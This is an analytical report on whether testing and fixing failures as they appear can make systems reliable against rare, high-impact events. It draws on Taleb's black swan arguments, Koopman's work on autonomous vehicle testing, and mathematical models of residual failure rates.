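# Black Swans and the Limits of Refining Systems from Common Cases to Rare Ones

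## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers make many systems dependable by running them, finding out what fails, repairing it and running them again. This method depends on failures turning up, but some events are so rare that engineers may not see one until it has done its damage, and in some fields those events cause most of the harm. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for an event that lies outside what people expected, has a very large effect and looks predictable only afterwards. Safety engineers have worked on a related problem for decades under names such as tail risk.

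In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth discusses a self-driving car that completes 99 trips in 100 without help and on the remaining trip needs a human to step in to prevent an accident. He imagines its engineers driving it around and fixing each problem as it comes up. Suppose they have logged 10,000 trips and 100 interventions. The overall intervention rate very probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the engineers know a good deal about any cause that produced ten or twenty of the interventions. But they most likely know nothing about a cause that occurs once in a million trips, because it had only about a one-in-100 chance of appearing in the log. They also can't tell from the log how bad the worst unseen failures would be. The question is whether more driving and fixing can close this gap in their knowledge.

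### The find-and-fix loop

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini describe the simplest form of the loop, in which a program runs until it fails, someone tries to remove the fault that caused the failure, and the program runs again until the next failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls it "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). This report uses the general name find-and-fix refinement. The loop has five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

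1. The engineers operate the system, in tests or in service. The conditions have to resemble those of later use, since a program that is reliable at one site may be much less so at another.
2. Somebody observes a failure. A crash is hard to miss, but people easily dismiss a near miss. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, insists that an event which could have been severe and happened to hurt nobody is still a safety problem.
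3. The engineers diagnose it, which includes deciding how wide the fault is. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. An engineer who had seen only one missed pedestrian might have blamed something much narrower.
4. They repair it, by changing a part, some code or the data that trains a machine-learning system. The repair may do nothing, or it may add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad fix can make things.
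5. They operate the system again. Littlewood and Strigini see no other way to become confident in a repair than to run the software for a long time without a failure that stems from it.

The loop also works only if the operator survives the first failure of each kind. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth gives the example of Knight Capital, which had been the largest high-frequency trader in American shares. On 1 August 2012, someone there deployed faulty software to the live market. Find-and-fix refinement worked in a narrow sense, because the staff fixed the problem about 45 minutes later, but by then the firm was finished.

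### Very large events and very many kinds of event

Rare events can make the loop fail in two different ways, which the literature tends to conflate, partly because writers use "heavy tail" and "long tail" for both.

A heavy tail of sizes is a distribution of losses in which a few very large events make up much of the total. *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains that hurricane damage has a heavy tail and human height does not. A new record for hurricane damage can be more than double the old one, which nobody expects of a new record for height. Before 2005, the costliest hurricane in the United States was Andrew, at $41.5 billion. Katrina then cost $91 billion (both figures in 2011 dollars).

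Wentworth imagines a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months, but about once a year they reach $5 million, about once a decade $25 million, and in general N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months. After every big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of the fires but done nothing about the ones that can ruin it. Wentworth concludes that the company's expected loss is still infinite, as it was before this work.

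That conclusion requires a heavier tail than the one in his own figures. Suppose monthly claims are never below $1 million and reach N million dollars or more once every N^1.5 months. The average is then $3 million a month, which is finite but still more than the company earns. Months with claims of $25 million or more are fewer than one in 100 but account for a fifth of the total. If the company prevented all claims in the other months, its average would fall to about $0.6 million a month and it would make money, at least until a very bad month. The average becomes infinite only if large losses become rarer much more slowly as their size increases, for instance if claims reached N million dollars or more once every √N months. Preventing the smaller fires could not then make the average finite.

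So the exact shape of the tail matters a great deal, and ordinary losses are a poor guide to it. One reader objected to Wentworth that an insurer cannot lose more than the sum of its policy limits, so the tail must end somewhere. Another added that all the claims so far could fit a power law (the kind of curve in the example) well whether or not the tail ends.

A long tail of kinds is a problem because it contains very many different failure situations that are each rare but together are not, even if no single event is enormous. Suppose a car can fail in 10,000 different situations, and each arises once in ten million trips. Together they cause a failure on one trip in 1,000. After a million trips, the engineers will have met about 950 of these situations. Even if they fixed each one perfectly the first time it occurred, the failure rate would have fallen only to about one trip in 1,100.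 If all the failures had a single cause, one repair would have been enough.

Wentworth suggests that so many kinds could come from interactions between parts of a system. If a system has 100 subsystems and any six can combine to cause trouble, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem can arise. This is too high because it counts the same six subsystems again in every order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far more than any team could work through. Koopman describes something similar in driving, where many of his examples are ordinary things in a new combination. For instance, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign calls for different driving from a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

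Koopman would call these edge cases, meaning situations that the system's design or training data did not cover adequately, however common they are on the street. Rarity is also different from difficulty. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) cautions that a neural network may handle a rare case that was absent from its development, while a pedestrian almost hidden behind something is hard to detect regardless.

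Some of Wentworth's readers doubted that a long tail of kinds defeats the loop. One argued that real cars at the 99% level fail because the software mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one, not because of six-way interactions, and that a huge number of possible failures may still have a low total probability. This seems right about cars at that level, but it leaves open what remains once engineers have fixed the common mistakes. Another reader pointed out that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth agreed, but replied that this software is full of bugs that its makers can tolerate; if one bug in a hundred killed somebody, lawsuits would have closed those companies years ago. The same reader then suggested that a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below a threshold, which differs from field to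 field, and that testing and fixing may be enough to reach it in some fields. On that view, the argument cannot go much further without numbers.

### Being safe and being shown to be safe

The claim that refinement "reliably covers" rare events can mean that the system is safe against them, or that people have good grounds to believe it is. Littlewood and Strigini call the first achieving dependability and the second validating it, and their paper is mainly about validation. They allow that good design practice might produce a system that almost never fails, but write that "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had been through a very great deal of use. For example, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of down-time a year until a large outage in January 1990, but establishing this took statistics from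 very many switches in service.

The opposite case is more dangerous. A system can be unsafe and have a spotless record because nobody has run it for long enough.

A useful claim states the kind of failure, the conditions and the rate. It also states how much confidence in it is justified, because grounds for belief come in degrees. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) observes that certainty is rarely available and that much of the doubt is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in people's knowledge rather than from chance in the system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked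 back on their paper after 20 years and still thought its message valid. The main change they would have made was to give more weight to confidence in the claim. They also said they had never set one numerical limit for all systems, although some readers thought they had. How strong a claim anyone can support depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

### Failure rate and exposure

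A system's failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, and its exposure is the amount of use it has had. The right unit depends on the system's job. Hours suit a system that controls something continuously, while a reactor's emergency shutdown system is better measured in demands, the occasions on which it has to act. After a period of find-and-fix refinement, the rate that matters is the residual failure rate, which is the rate of failures still expected after all the fixes so far.

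Some required failure rates are very low. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is well within what engineers call ultra-high reliability, a dangerous-failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board.

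The simplest link between rate and exposure is the Poisson model. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in an exposure T is e^(-rT), where e is about 2.718. Koopman compares the odds of dying in a car crash to those of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets for every mile driven, which works out at roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car is that dangerous and its makers test it for ten million miles, rT is 0.1 and the chance of a test without a death is e^(-0.1), or about 90%. That chance would be 37% for a car ten times as dangerous and 99% for a car one-tenth as dangerous. Ten million miles without a death is therefore some evidence that a car is not the most dangerous of these three, but it hardly helps distinguish between the other two.

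The model's constant rate suits only an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, as Zhao and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The loop tends to break these conditions because a repair changes the vehicle. If a test car killed someone, the redesign that followed could make the earlier data obsolete.

It is also doubtful that errors are independent. Human drivers vary in how they react, but a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake in the same hour. The journalist Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on a power cut that puts out all the traffic lights in a city. If 98% of the vehicles cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has about 20 in trouble at once.

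### The swan and the problem of induction

These conditions reflect the old problem of induction, which philosophers associate above all with David Hume. No number of observed cases logically guarantees that the next one will be like them. The standard example is the swan. The Roman poet Juvenal, in the second century, compared something very rare to a black swan, and Londoners of the 16th century used the phrase for an impossibility, since every swan on record in Europe was white. In 1697 Dutch explorers led by Willem de Vlamingh saw black swans in Western Australia. The European record was large and, as far as it went, accurate, but it included no observations from the place where black swans lived, so more years of watching swans on the Thames would not have helped. The Poisson model eases the problem by quantifying how much evidence a clean record provides, but only as long as the future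 resembles the conditions of the record. The swans themselves harmed no one; Taleb added the condition that a black swan has a large effect.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability theory gives exact results about systems whose distribution of losses or failures is known, but it cannot determine which distribution a real system has. Models of repair show how quickly a failure rate should fall as engineers remove faults, but only given assumptions about the repairs. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that most such models assumed either that every fix was perfect or that the effects of bad fixes averaged out. Statistical extrapolation estimates events larger than any on record. It works if the same process produces both the recorded events and the larger ones, which the data cannot guarantee.

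Experiments are better at establishing causes. A researcher can train a machine-learning system with and without a rare case and measure the difference, but only for rare cases that somebody thought of. Engineering analysis has a similar limit. Unlike find-and-fix refinement, it can deal with a hazard before it harms anyone, but Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terminology of industry safety standards is built around hazards that someone has specifically identified. Even a mathematical proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out.

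Service records are the only evidence that covers all the conditions a system actually met, including those nobody foresaw. But they are available only after the exposure, often describe an older version of the system, and rarely show which of many precautions made the difference. Combining different kinds of evidence has a limited benefit. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development history followed by a long failure-free test justified more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Accident investigations provide details that service records lack, including whether anybody had foreseen the event and what they did about it. They can't be used to estimate a rate, because investigators don't examine the thousands of ordinary days on which the same weakness was present and nothing happened.

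## Taleb's argument that rare, large events escape statistics

Nassim Taleb traded derivatives for nearly two decades before he became a full-time scholar of risk, and most of his examples come from finance. *The Black Swan* (2007) defines a black swan as an event that comes as a surprise, has a very large effect, and is predictable only in hindsight. The effect can be good or bad.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on who is observing it. *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, Taleb's 2011 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes black swans as deviations that are unpredicted "in the eyes of a given observer". A rare and harmful event is therefore not a black swan to someone who predicted it. Taleb called the COVID-19 pandemic a white swan because a global pandemic was certain to come at some point. He calls a rare, consequential event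 that still fits a known statistical pattern a grey swan.

### The turkey

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, an essay for the website Edge, Taleb (2008) describes a turkey that people feed every day for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the turkey's statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare, until they kill it on day 1,001.

The turkey's arithmetic could be correct. If every day carried the same independent chance of slaughter, 1,000 days without one would justify 95% confidence that the chance is below about 0.3% a day. The turkey's mistake is to assume that the chance is the same every day, when the butcher works to a calendar. The turkey is most confident on the evening before the slaughter, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher.

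Taleb's examples of people who make the turkey's mistake are mostly bankers. Someone sold a friend of his a package of subprime loans by arguing that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe. The mortgage lender IndyMac made steady profits for years, then lost about $600 million in 2007.

### Mediocristan and Extremistan

Taleb sorts quantities into two imaginary countries, Mediocristan and Extremistan. In Mediocristan, no single observation can change the total much. For example, adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their combined weight. In Extremistan, one observation can exceed all the others combined, as a billionaire's wealth would if he joined the same sample. Quantities in Mediocristan have thin tails, while those in Extremistan have heavy tails, which Taleb calls fat or thick.

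In his technical book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb uses pairs of strangers to contrast height with wealth. If two people have an extraordinary combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined fortune of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

The bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has thin tails. The chance of exceeding its mean by at least three standard deviations is 0.00135, so the chance of doing so twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million. The chance of exceeding it once by six standard deviations is about one in a billion, which makes two moderate surprises some 1,800 times likelier than one surprise of double the size. Under a heavy tail, the single large surprise is likelier. Wentworth's imaginary fire insurer has a one-in-350 chance of a $50 million month, but only a one-in-15,600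 chance that two given months both reach $25 million. Engineers in Taleb's thin-tailed Mediocristan can therefore expect a disaster to build up from smaller troubles of a size they have already met, while in heavy-tailed Extremistan it is more likely to be a single event larger than any they have recorded.

A system with a heavy tail can spend more of its time looking calm than a Gaussian one, though people often assume that heavy tails mean more frequent upsets. A Gaussian quantity stays within one standard deviation of its mean 68% of the time, while Taleb puts the figure at 75% to 95% for tails as thick as those of financial markets.

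Casinos belong in Mediocristan, and their rules fix the odds. Taleb uses the term "ludic fallacy", from the Latin for "game", for the belief that uncertainty in life resembles uncertainty in such games. Statistics students mostly learn to calculate with given probabilities, but in practice the hard part is finding the probabilities. A test rig with a fixed list of conditions is also a game in this sense, and success on it carries over to the world only as far as the list resembles the world.

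### The steps of the argument

Taleb starts from the fact that estimating small probabilities takes large samples. He reckons that an event that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of data to estimate, and one that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. These figures are, if anything, too low. On the Poisson model, someone who watches for three times the average interval between events still has a 5% chance of seeing none, and the typical error in their estimate of the rate is more than half the true rate.

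These errors matter most where the loss is largest, because an event's contribution to expected harm is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose a plant has one fault that costs $10,000 and occurs ten times a year, and another that costs $1 billion and occurs once in 1,000 years. The first contributes $100,000 a year to expected harm, and the second contributes $1 million. Engineers could use a ten-year log to estimate the first fault's rate to within about 10%, but the log would most likely contain no instance of the second. If they believed that the second fault occurred once in 10,000 years, they would find no evidence against this in the log, and they would estimate the total annual harm at $200,000 instead of $1.1 million.

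When data on rare events is scarce, people usually fit a curve to the common events and extend it. Taleb objects that people see events but not the distribution that produced them, and that many distributions can fit the same events while giving different probabilities for larger ones. He calls this the inverse problem. The rarer the event, the more any estimate of its probability depends on theory. In August 2007, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a financial economist who was surprised by a string of market events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb points out that the economist could not have observed that frequency in his lifetime, so the number must have come from a model.

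Records also understate the risk of catastrophe, because a firm that a catastrophe has destroyed stops supplying data. The histories of the surviving firms therefore make their business look safer than it is. A record without large deviations, however long, can't rule out a heavy tail, although a single huge deviation can rule out a thin one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of Argentina's stock market, where one day's fall, on 12 August 2019, was enough to change the tail that anyone would have inferred from its history.

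Someone who has chosen the right family of curves must still estimate how quickly the tail declines. In a power law, the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^(-α). The tail exponent α is lower for heavier tails, and is 1.5 for the fire insurer. Taleb compared more than 40,000 estimates of α from samples of economic data and found a mean absolute error above 1. A smaller change in α can multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. He concludes that when the tail is heavy and the size of the loss matters, nobody should base a decision on a statistical estimate of the extremes.

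This argument and the turkey story are often told together, but they concern different problems. This argument is about a shortage of data, which a long enough record would eventually fix if conditions stayed the same. A longer record would not have saved the turkey, because its conditions were about to change.

### The 2009 study of market prices

Taleb tested part of the argument on prices in a 2009 paper, which he later attached to his testimony. He writes of 38 economic variables, although his table lists 43. The variables are daily prices of share indices, currencies, interest-rate securities and commodities, with 16 to 56 years of data for each. He believes they cover about 98% of traded volume.

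Taleb calculated the fourth moment of each variable, which is the average of the fourth powers of its price changes. A change ten times as large counts 10,000 times as much, so the result depends heavily on the extremes. If 10,000 observations came from a Gaussian distribution, the largest should supply about 0.6% of the total. In Taleb's data, the largest day supplied 94% for silver over 46 years and 79% for the S&P 500 over 56 years, but only 2% for wheat. The median across the 43 variables was 12%, and in seven of them one day supplied more than half. Taleb's 2008 essay slightly overstates these shares. It gives a range of 70% to 90% for eight variables, including sugar and the yen, but the table lists 30% for sugar and 27% for the yen.

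Nobody can measure the fourth moment of such prices with useful accuracy. Statisticians need it to judge how good an estimate of variance is, so the result also undermines the many financial methods that rely on variance. A single day can dominate the fourth moment but contribute much less to other measures of a market. Taleb's figures imply that the S&P 500's largest daily move, presumably the crash of October 1987, was about 25 standard deviations and accounted for roughly 5% of the variance and well under 1% of the index's total movement.

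Taleb also claims in the paper that returns do not become more Gaussian over longer periods. The evidence for this is mixed. The table appears to normalize the fourth moment so that a Gaussian has a value of 3. For the S&P 500, the fourth moment fell from 38 for one-day returns to 5 for 66-day returns, while for gold it rose from 12 to 17. Taleb attributes such falls to small samples and expects the fourth moment to jump again after the next extreme day.

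Two further results matter more for anyone who hopes to learn about large failures from small ones. First, large moves had no typical size. Upward moves of more than 10 times the mean deviation (the average distance from the mean) averaged 14 times that deviation, and those of more than 20 times averaged 36 times, though there were only six of them. Thin-tailed quantities behave more like human lifespans, where the expected time remaining shrinks with age. A woman of 79 can expect about ten more years, and a woman of 90 fewer than five. Second, a year's ordinary variation predicted the next year's, but its extreme losses did not. A record can therefore be a good guide to ordinary variation and a poor one to extremes, though these results are not evidence that machines behave as prices do.

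### How many observations an average needs

In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) proposed a way to compare how quickly averages stabilize under different distributions. His best-known case is the "80/20" Pareto distribution, which is named after the observation that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land and has a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1.14. He found that its average needs over a billion times more data to stabilize than a Gaussian's. In the later book, he matched 30 observations from a Gaussian with a hundred billion from the Pareto.

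The numbers are so large because averages of heavy-tailed data converge very slowly. For a Gaussian, the typical error of an average of n observations is proportional to n^(-1/2), so halving the error takes four times the data. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, the error is proportional to n^(-(1-1/α)) once n is large. With α at 1.14, the exponent is about -0.12, and halving the error takes about 280 times the data.

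The figure of a hundred billion deserves less attention than it gets. The same table in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives about 1.9 million observations for a one-tailed distribution with an exponent of 1.25, and only 737 for an exponent of 1.5, so someone who doesn't know the exponent precisely can't say how much data would be enough. The figure is also so high because Taleb compares absolute errors, and the heavy-tailed average starts out with a much larger one. Reducing the error by the same proportion as 30 Gaussian observations do would take about a million observations, which is still more than anyone counting disasters could collect.

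Taleb still considers statistics useful here, and recommends estimating the tail exponent, α, and calculating the mean from it. For a simple Pareto distribution with a minimum of L, the mean is Lα/(α-1). This works better than averaging the sample because the fitted curve accounts for extremes that the sample lacks. But the curve has to hold beyond the data, and the mean is very sensitive to α, rising from 5L when α is 1.25 to about 8L when α is 1.14. In 2009 Taleb was much less hopeful, and wrote that even extreme value theory, the branch of statistics devoted to such extrapolation, does not reduce this calibration error.

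### The fourth quadrant

Taleb judges where statistics is safe by whether the payoff is simple or complex and whether the distribution has thin or heavy tails. A payoff is simple if it depends only on whether something happens, as with a bet on an election, and complex if it also depends on the size of the event, as with a loan portfolio. The judgments below come from his 2009 paper, but the engineering examples are not his.

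| | Simple payoff | Complex payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tail** | First quadrant, extremely safe. Will a machined shaft fit its bearing? | Second quadrant, safe. How much will the passengers on a full airliner weigh? |
| **Heavy tail** | Third quadrant, safe. Will the grid have a power cut this month? | Fourth quadrant, dangerous. How many homes will the worst power cut of the century affect? |

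A grid operator can know how many months have a power cut while being badly wrong about the size of the largest ones. But the same error can lead someone to buy the wrong number of emergency generators. Taleb thinks people should stop relying on models of the extremes in the fourth quadrant, because no model there deserves more trust than any other.

Taleb's label "safe" for the third quadrant needs qualifying, because a simple payoff removes only the uncertainty about the size of an outcome. Its probability may still be too small to observe. Taleb lists life and death among the simple payoffs, and whether a car kills somebody on a given mile is a yes-or-no question. But deaths are so rare per mile that ten million miles without one are weak evidence about a driverless car's safety.

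### What Taleb recommends instead of prediction

People usually can't change how large events are distributed, so Taleb advises them to change what such events can do to them, most directly by limiting their exposure. If a contract or the layout of a plant caps the loss, the part of the tail beyond the cap no longer matters. His version for investors, the "barbell", puts most of a portfolio into something like government bills and the rest into very risky securities. Someone who puts 90% into bills can lose at most about 10%. But the cap must be low enough to help. Taleb notes that an insurer may cap every claim and still face so many claims that its total loss is practically uncapped.

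Taleb also recommends redundancy, meaning capacity that looks wasteful on an ordinary day, such as a second kidney or idle cash. It works like insurance, but firms that optimize tend to cut it. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its average daily transaction volume, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have broken the clearing system.

For Taleb, a robust system can withstand large shocks without anyone having to forecast them. He argues that the common approach of preparing for the worst event on record is not enough, and gives the example of a town that builds levees to the height of its worst known flood. That flood was higher than any before it, so levees built by the same rule a day earlier would have failed.

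Taleb believes that people can measure fragility even when they can't forecast the event that will expose it, by checking whether harm grows faster than stress. For example, if 10% more traffic delays drivers far more than 10% less traffic would spare them, the road is fragile to surges, whatever causes them. He calls such a response concave, and calls a response convex when variation brings more gain than loss. Measuring fragility this way may be his most useful suggestion for engineers, since they can often test a system under extra load without knowing how often that load will occur, though they still have to think of the right kind of load.

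Taleb also argues that forecasts of extreme risk do harm, because they encourage people to take risks even when they know the numbers are unreliable. In his testimony to Congress, he cited an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave sentences 50% longer when the dice showed a high number. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant numbers sway professionals, but weaker evidence that an honest, uncertain estimate is worse than none.

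### When trial and error works

Taleb still sees value in learning from failure. In *Antifragile* (2012), he praises aviation because the industry learns from each crash how to make later flights safer. In banking, by contrast, one bank's collapse makes others more likely to collapse. He attributes the difference to the kind of error each industry makes. A plane crash is small relative to the whole of aviation and does not spread to other flights, whereas banks are entangled, so their errors spread and compound. Taleb calls trial and error in aviation convex because the harm from each failure is limited, while every later flight benefits from the lesson.

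*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses a thought experiment to show where this stops working. An ordinary airliner crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and the sensible response is to make crashes rarer. If a crash could kill everybody who has ever flown, counting such crashes would be pointless, and the only useful precaution would be to limit the effect of one. Taleb considers banking close to this case. He says the large American banks lost more in 1982 than they had made in their whole history, and that the savings-and-loan industry did the same in 1991.

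The find-and-fix loop depends on errors being small and separate, and these conditions can fail in technology as well as in finance. Knight Capital repaired its trading software within the hour, but its first error was large relative to the firm. Errors are also not separate in a fleet of cars that all run the same program, because every car shares the same flaws.

### Critics and replies

Statisticians have complained that Taleb blames their subject for other people's misuse of it. Taleb reports that speakers at an American Statistical Association session on black swans, held in Denver in August 2008, insisted on the difference between statisticians and people who pick up tools from textbooks without really understanding them. He agreed, and wrote that he had never disagreed with the people who build the field, only with users of its methods. The dispute is therefore much narrower than his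 language suggests. The mathematician David Aldous found him sensible, even prescient, on financial markets, but thought that elsewhere he tended towards irrelevance or "ridiculous exaggeration".

Statisticians can also reply that not all their methods depend on the bell curve. Robust methods limit the influence of outliers, and nonparametric methods assume no particular curve. Taleb answers that a measure that hardly changes when an extreme event occurs is of little use for understanding extreme events, and that a method based only on observed frequencies assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst observation. He is right that these methods are poor tools for extremes. But his answer does not rule out methods designed for extrapolation, such as estimating the tail exponent, which he himself recommends.

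A more philosophical objection is that nobody could refute the idea of a black swan. Any large surprise seems to confirm it, no quiet period counts against it, and the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another. Taleb accepts that black swans depend on the observer and regards this as the point. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. He thinks an "objective" model of black swans would defeat the purpose, since the concept describes incomplete knowledge. This is a fair defence of a definition, which can be useful without being true or false. The dependence on the observer also matters in practice, because engineers who have not imagined a hazard can look for somebody who has.

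Particular claims still need to be open to refutation. A single observation 20 standard deviations from the mean would refute the claim that a quantity has a thin tail. The claim that a quantity has a heavy tail is much harder to refute, because a record without extreme events never counts decisively against it. When Taleb does not know the distribution, he assigns the case to Extremistan "for the sake of decision making". That is a rule of caution and should not be mistaken for a discovery about the system. In the technical book, he does allow that people can rule out a heavy tail if they understand the process very well.

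Engineers sometimes have that understanding, because many of their losses have physical limits. A car crash, for example, can kill only the people in and around the vehicles. In Taleb's mathematics, a limit on losses removes the worst difficulties, since every moment of the distribution is then finite. But he argues that the limit may be too high to help, and that a carmaker or airline, as a business, can lose everything it ever earned in a single episode. His argument applies most strongly to systems where one event can keep growing, such as a power grid or a fleet with shared software. When accidents stay separate, the limit on each loss removes much of the problem of size, but engineers still face many different ways to fail and would need a long record to find them.

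## Mathematical models of fixing failures as they appear

The length of the record that engineers need depends on how many kinds of failure contribute to a system's total failure rate and how common each kind is. A simple model of finding and fixing failures quantifies this relationship.

### The residual failure rate

Suppose a system faces a fixed set of hazards. Hazard i strikes at random at a constant average rate λ_i, independently of the others, and each strike causes a failure. The first time a hazard strikes, the engineers fix it at once, perfectly and without affecting anything else.

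Under the Poisson model, the chance that hazard i has not struck during an exposure T is e^(-λ_i·T). If it has not struck, it still adds λ_i to the failure rate, and if it has struck, it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore λ_i·e^(-λ_i·T), and the expected residual failure rate is the sum of these contributions:

R(T) = Σ λ_i·e^(-λ_i·T)

Suppose a machine has three hazards, which strike on average once every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 hours. At first it fails about every 10 hours. After 1,000 hours of running the machine and fixing each hazard that strikes, the expected rate is about one failure in 2,600 hours, nearly all of it from the 1,000-hour hazard. This rate is an average over the machine's possible histories. There is a 37% chance that the 1,000-hour hazard has not struck yet, in which case the machine will fail about once in 1,000 hours. Otherwise it will most likely fail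 about once in 100,000 hours.

### Estimating the rate from a log

Engineers don't know the λ_i, but they can still estimate R(T), because it equals the rate at which new kinds of failure appear. When every repair is perfect, every failure is the first of its kind. The expected number of kinds seen by time T is Σ(1-e^(-λ_i·T)), and its derivative with respect to T is R(T). If a fleet of cars has met four new kinds of failure in its latest 100,000 miles, a reasonable estimate is one failure per 25,000 miles. With only four events, though, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times the estimate.

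Another way to estimate R(T) is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It requires engineers to keep recording every occurrence of a hazard, even after they have taught the system to handle it. The expected number of hazards seen exactly once by time T is Σ λ_i·T·e^(-λ_i·T), which equals T times R(T), so dividing the observed number by T estimates the residual rate. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the chance that the next insect they catch will belong to a species they haven't recorded. A sample has probably missed many species if most of those in it appear only once, and few that the same traps could catch if every species appears dozens of times.

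Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this method to fuzzers, tools that test a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and looking for crashes. He treats each path an input can take through the code as a species, and a crash on that path as a separate species. The first crash is therefore a new species, so the chance of a new species is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a first crash. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

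The estimator works only if the chance of meeting each species stays roughly constant. Böhme's forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would reach can go wrong when that chance changes. After ten minutes on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme forecast 71.7% for minute 15. It actually reached 83.3%, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, which had changed what it was sampling.

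The estimate also covers only the inputs that a fuzzer can generate. Someone who applied the Good-Turing estimator to the colours of European swans would have put the chance of a new colour close to zero, which would have been correct for Europe.

The estimator also doesn't account for how much harm each failure does. Adding up the costs of the faults seen exactly once and dividing by the exposure would give the right answer on average, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. The plant from the previous section has a $1 billion fault that occurs once in 1,000 years. In 99 out of 100 ten-year logs, this calculation would leave out the fault. In the remaining log, it would put the fault's cost at $100 million a year instead of $1 million.

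### A bound that needs only the number of faults

A very common hazard adds little to the residual rate because the engineers have probably fixed it. A very rare one also adds little, because it seldom strikes. To find the rate that adds the most, set the derivative of λ·e^(-λT) with respect to λ to zero. This gives λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, used this to derive a bound for a program that starts with N faults:

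R(T) ≤ N/(eT)

Engineers can use this bound without knowing how often any fault causes a failure. They need only the number of faults, which they might estimate from the program's length. If a program starts with 100 faults, then after a million hours of use its expected failure rate is at most one in about 27,000 hours. The same program would need about 370 million hours of use for the bound to guarantee ultra-high reliability.

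The bound is usually pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have a rate of exactly 1/T. If the fault rates spanned five orders of magnitude, with the same number of faults in each tenfold range, the bound would be about four times too high. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound from research suggesting that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve.

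However, N may be so large that the bound is useless. Bishop and Bloomfield mention an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults, and testing and repair do not change its failure rate.

### Koopman's heavy tail ceiling

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) gave an example close to this extreme. He imagined a driverless car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers who test it for a billion miles, which he estimated as about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The result of the testing depends on how many different hazards cause the surprises.

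| | 100 hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| **Each hazard strikes once in** | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| **Average distance between failures before testing** | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| **Hazards found in a billion miles** | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| **Average distance between failures after testing** | About 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

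Koopman calls the lack of progress with 100,000 hazards the heavy tail ceiling. In this model, the ceiling is actually a very long plateau, because the engineers would eventually find every hazard. The distance between failures would reach 2.7 million miles after 100 billion miles, and 10 million miles after 230 billion.

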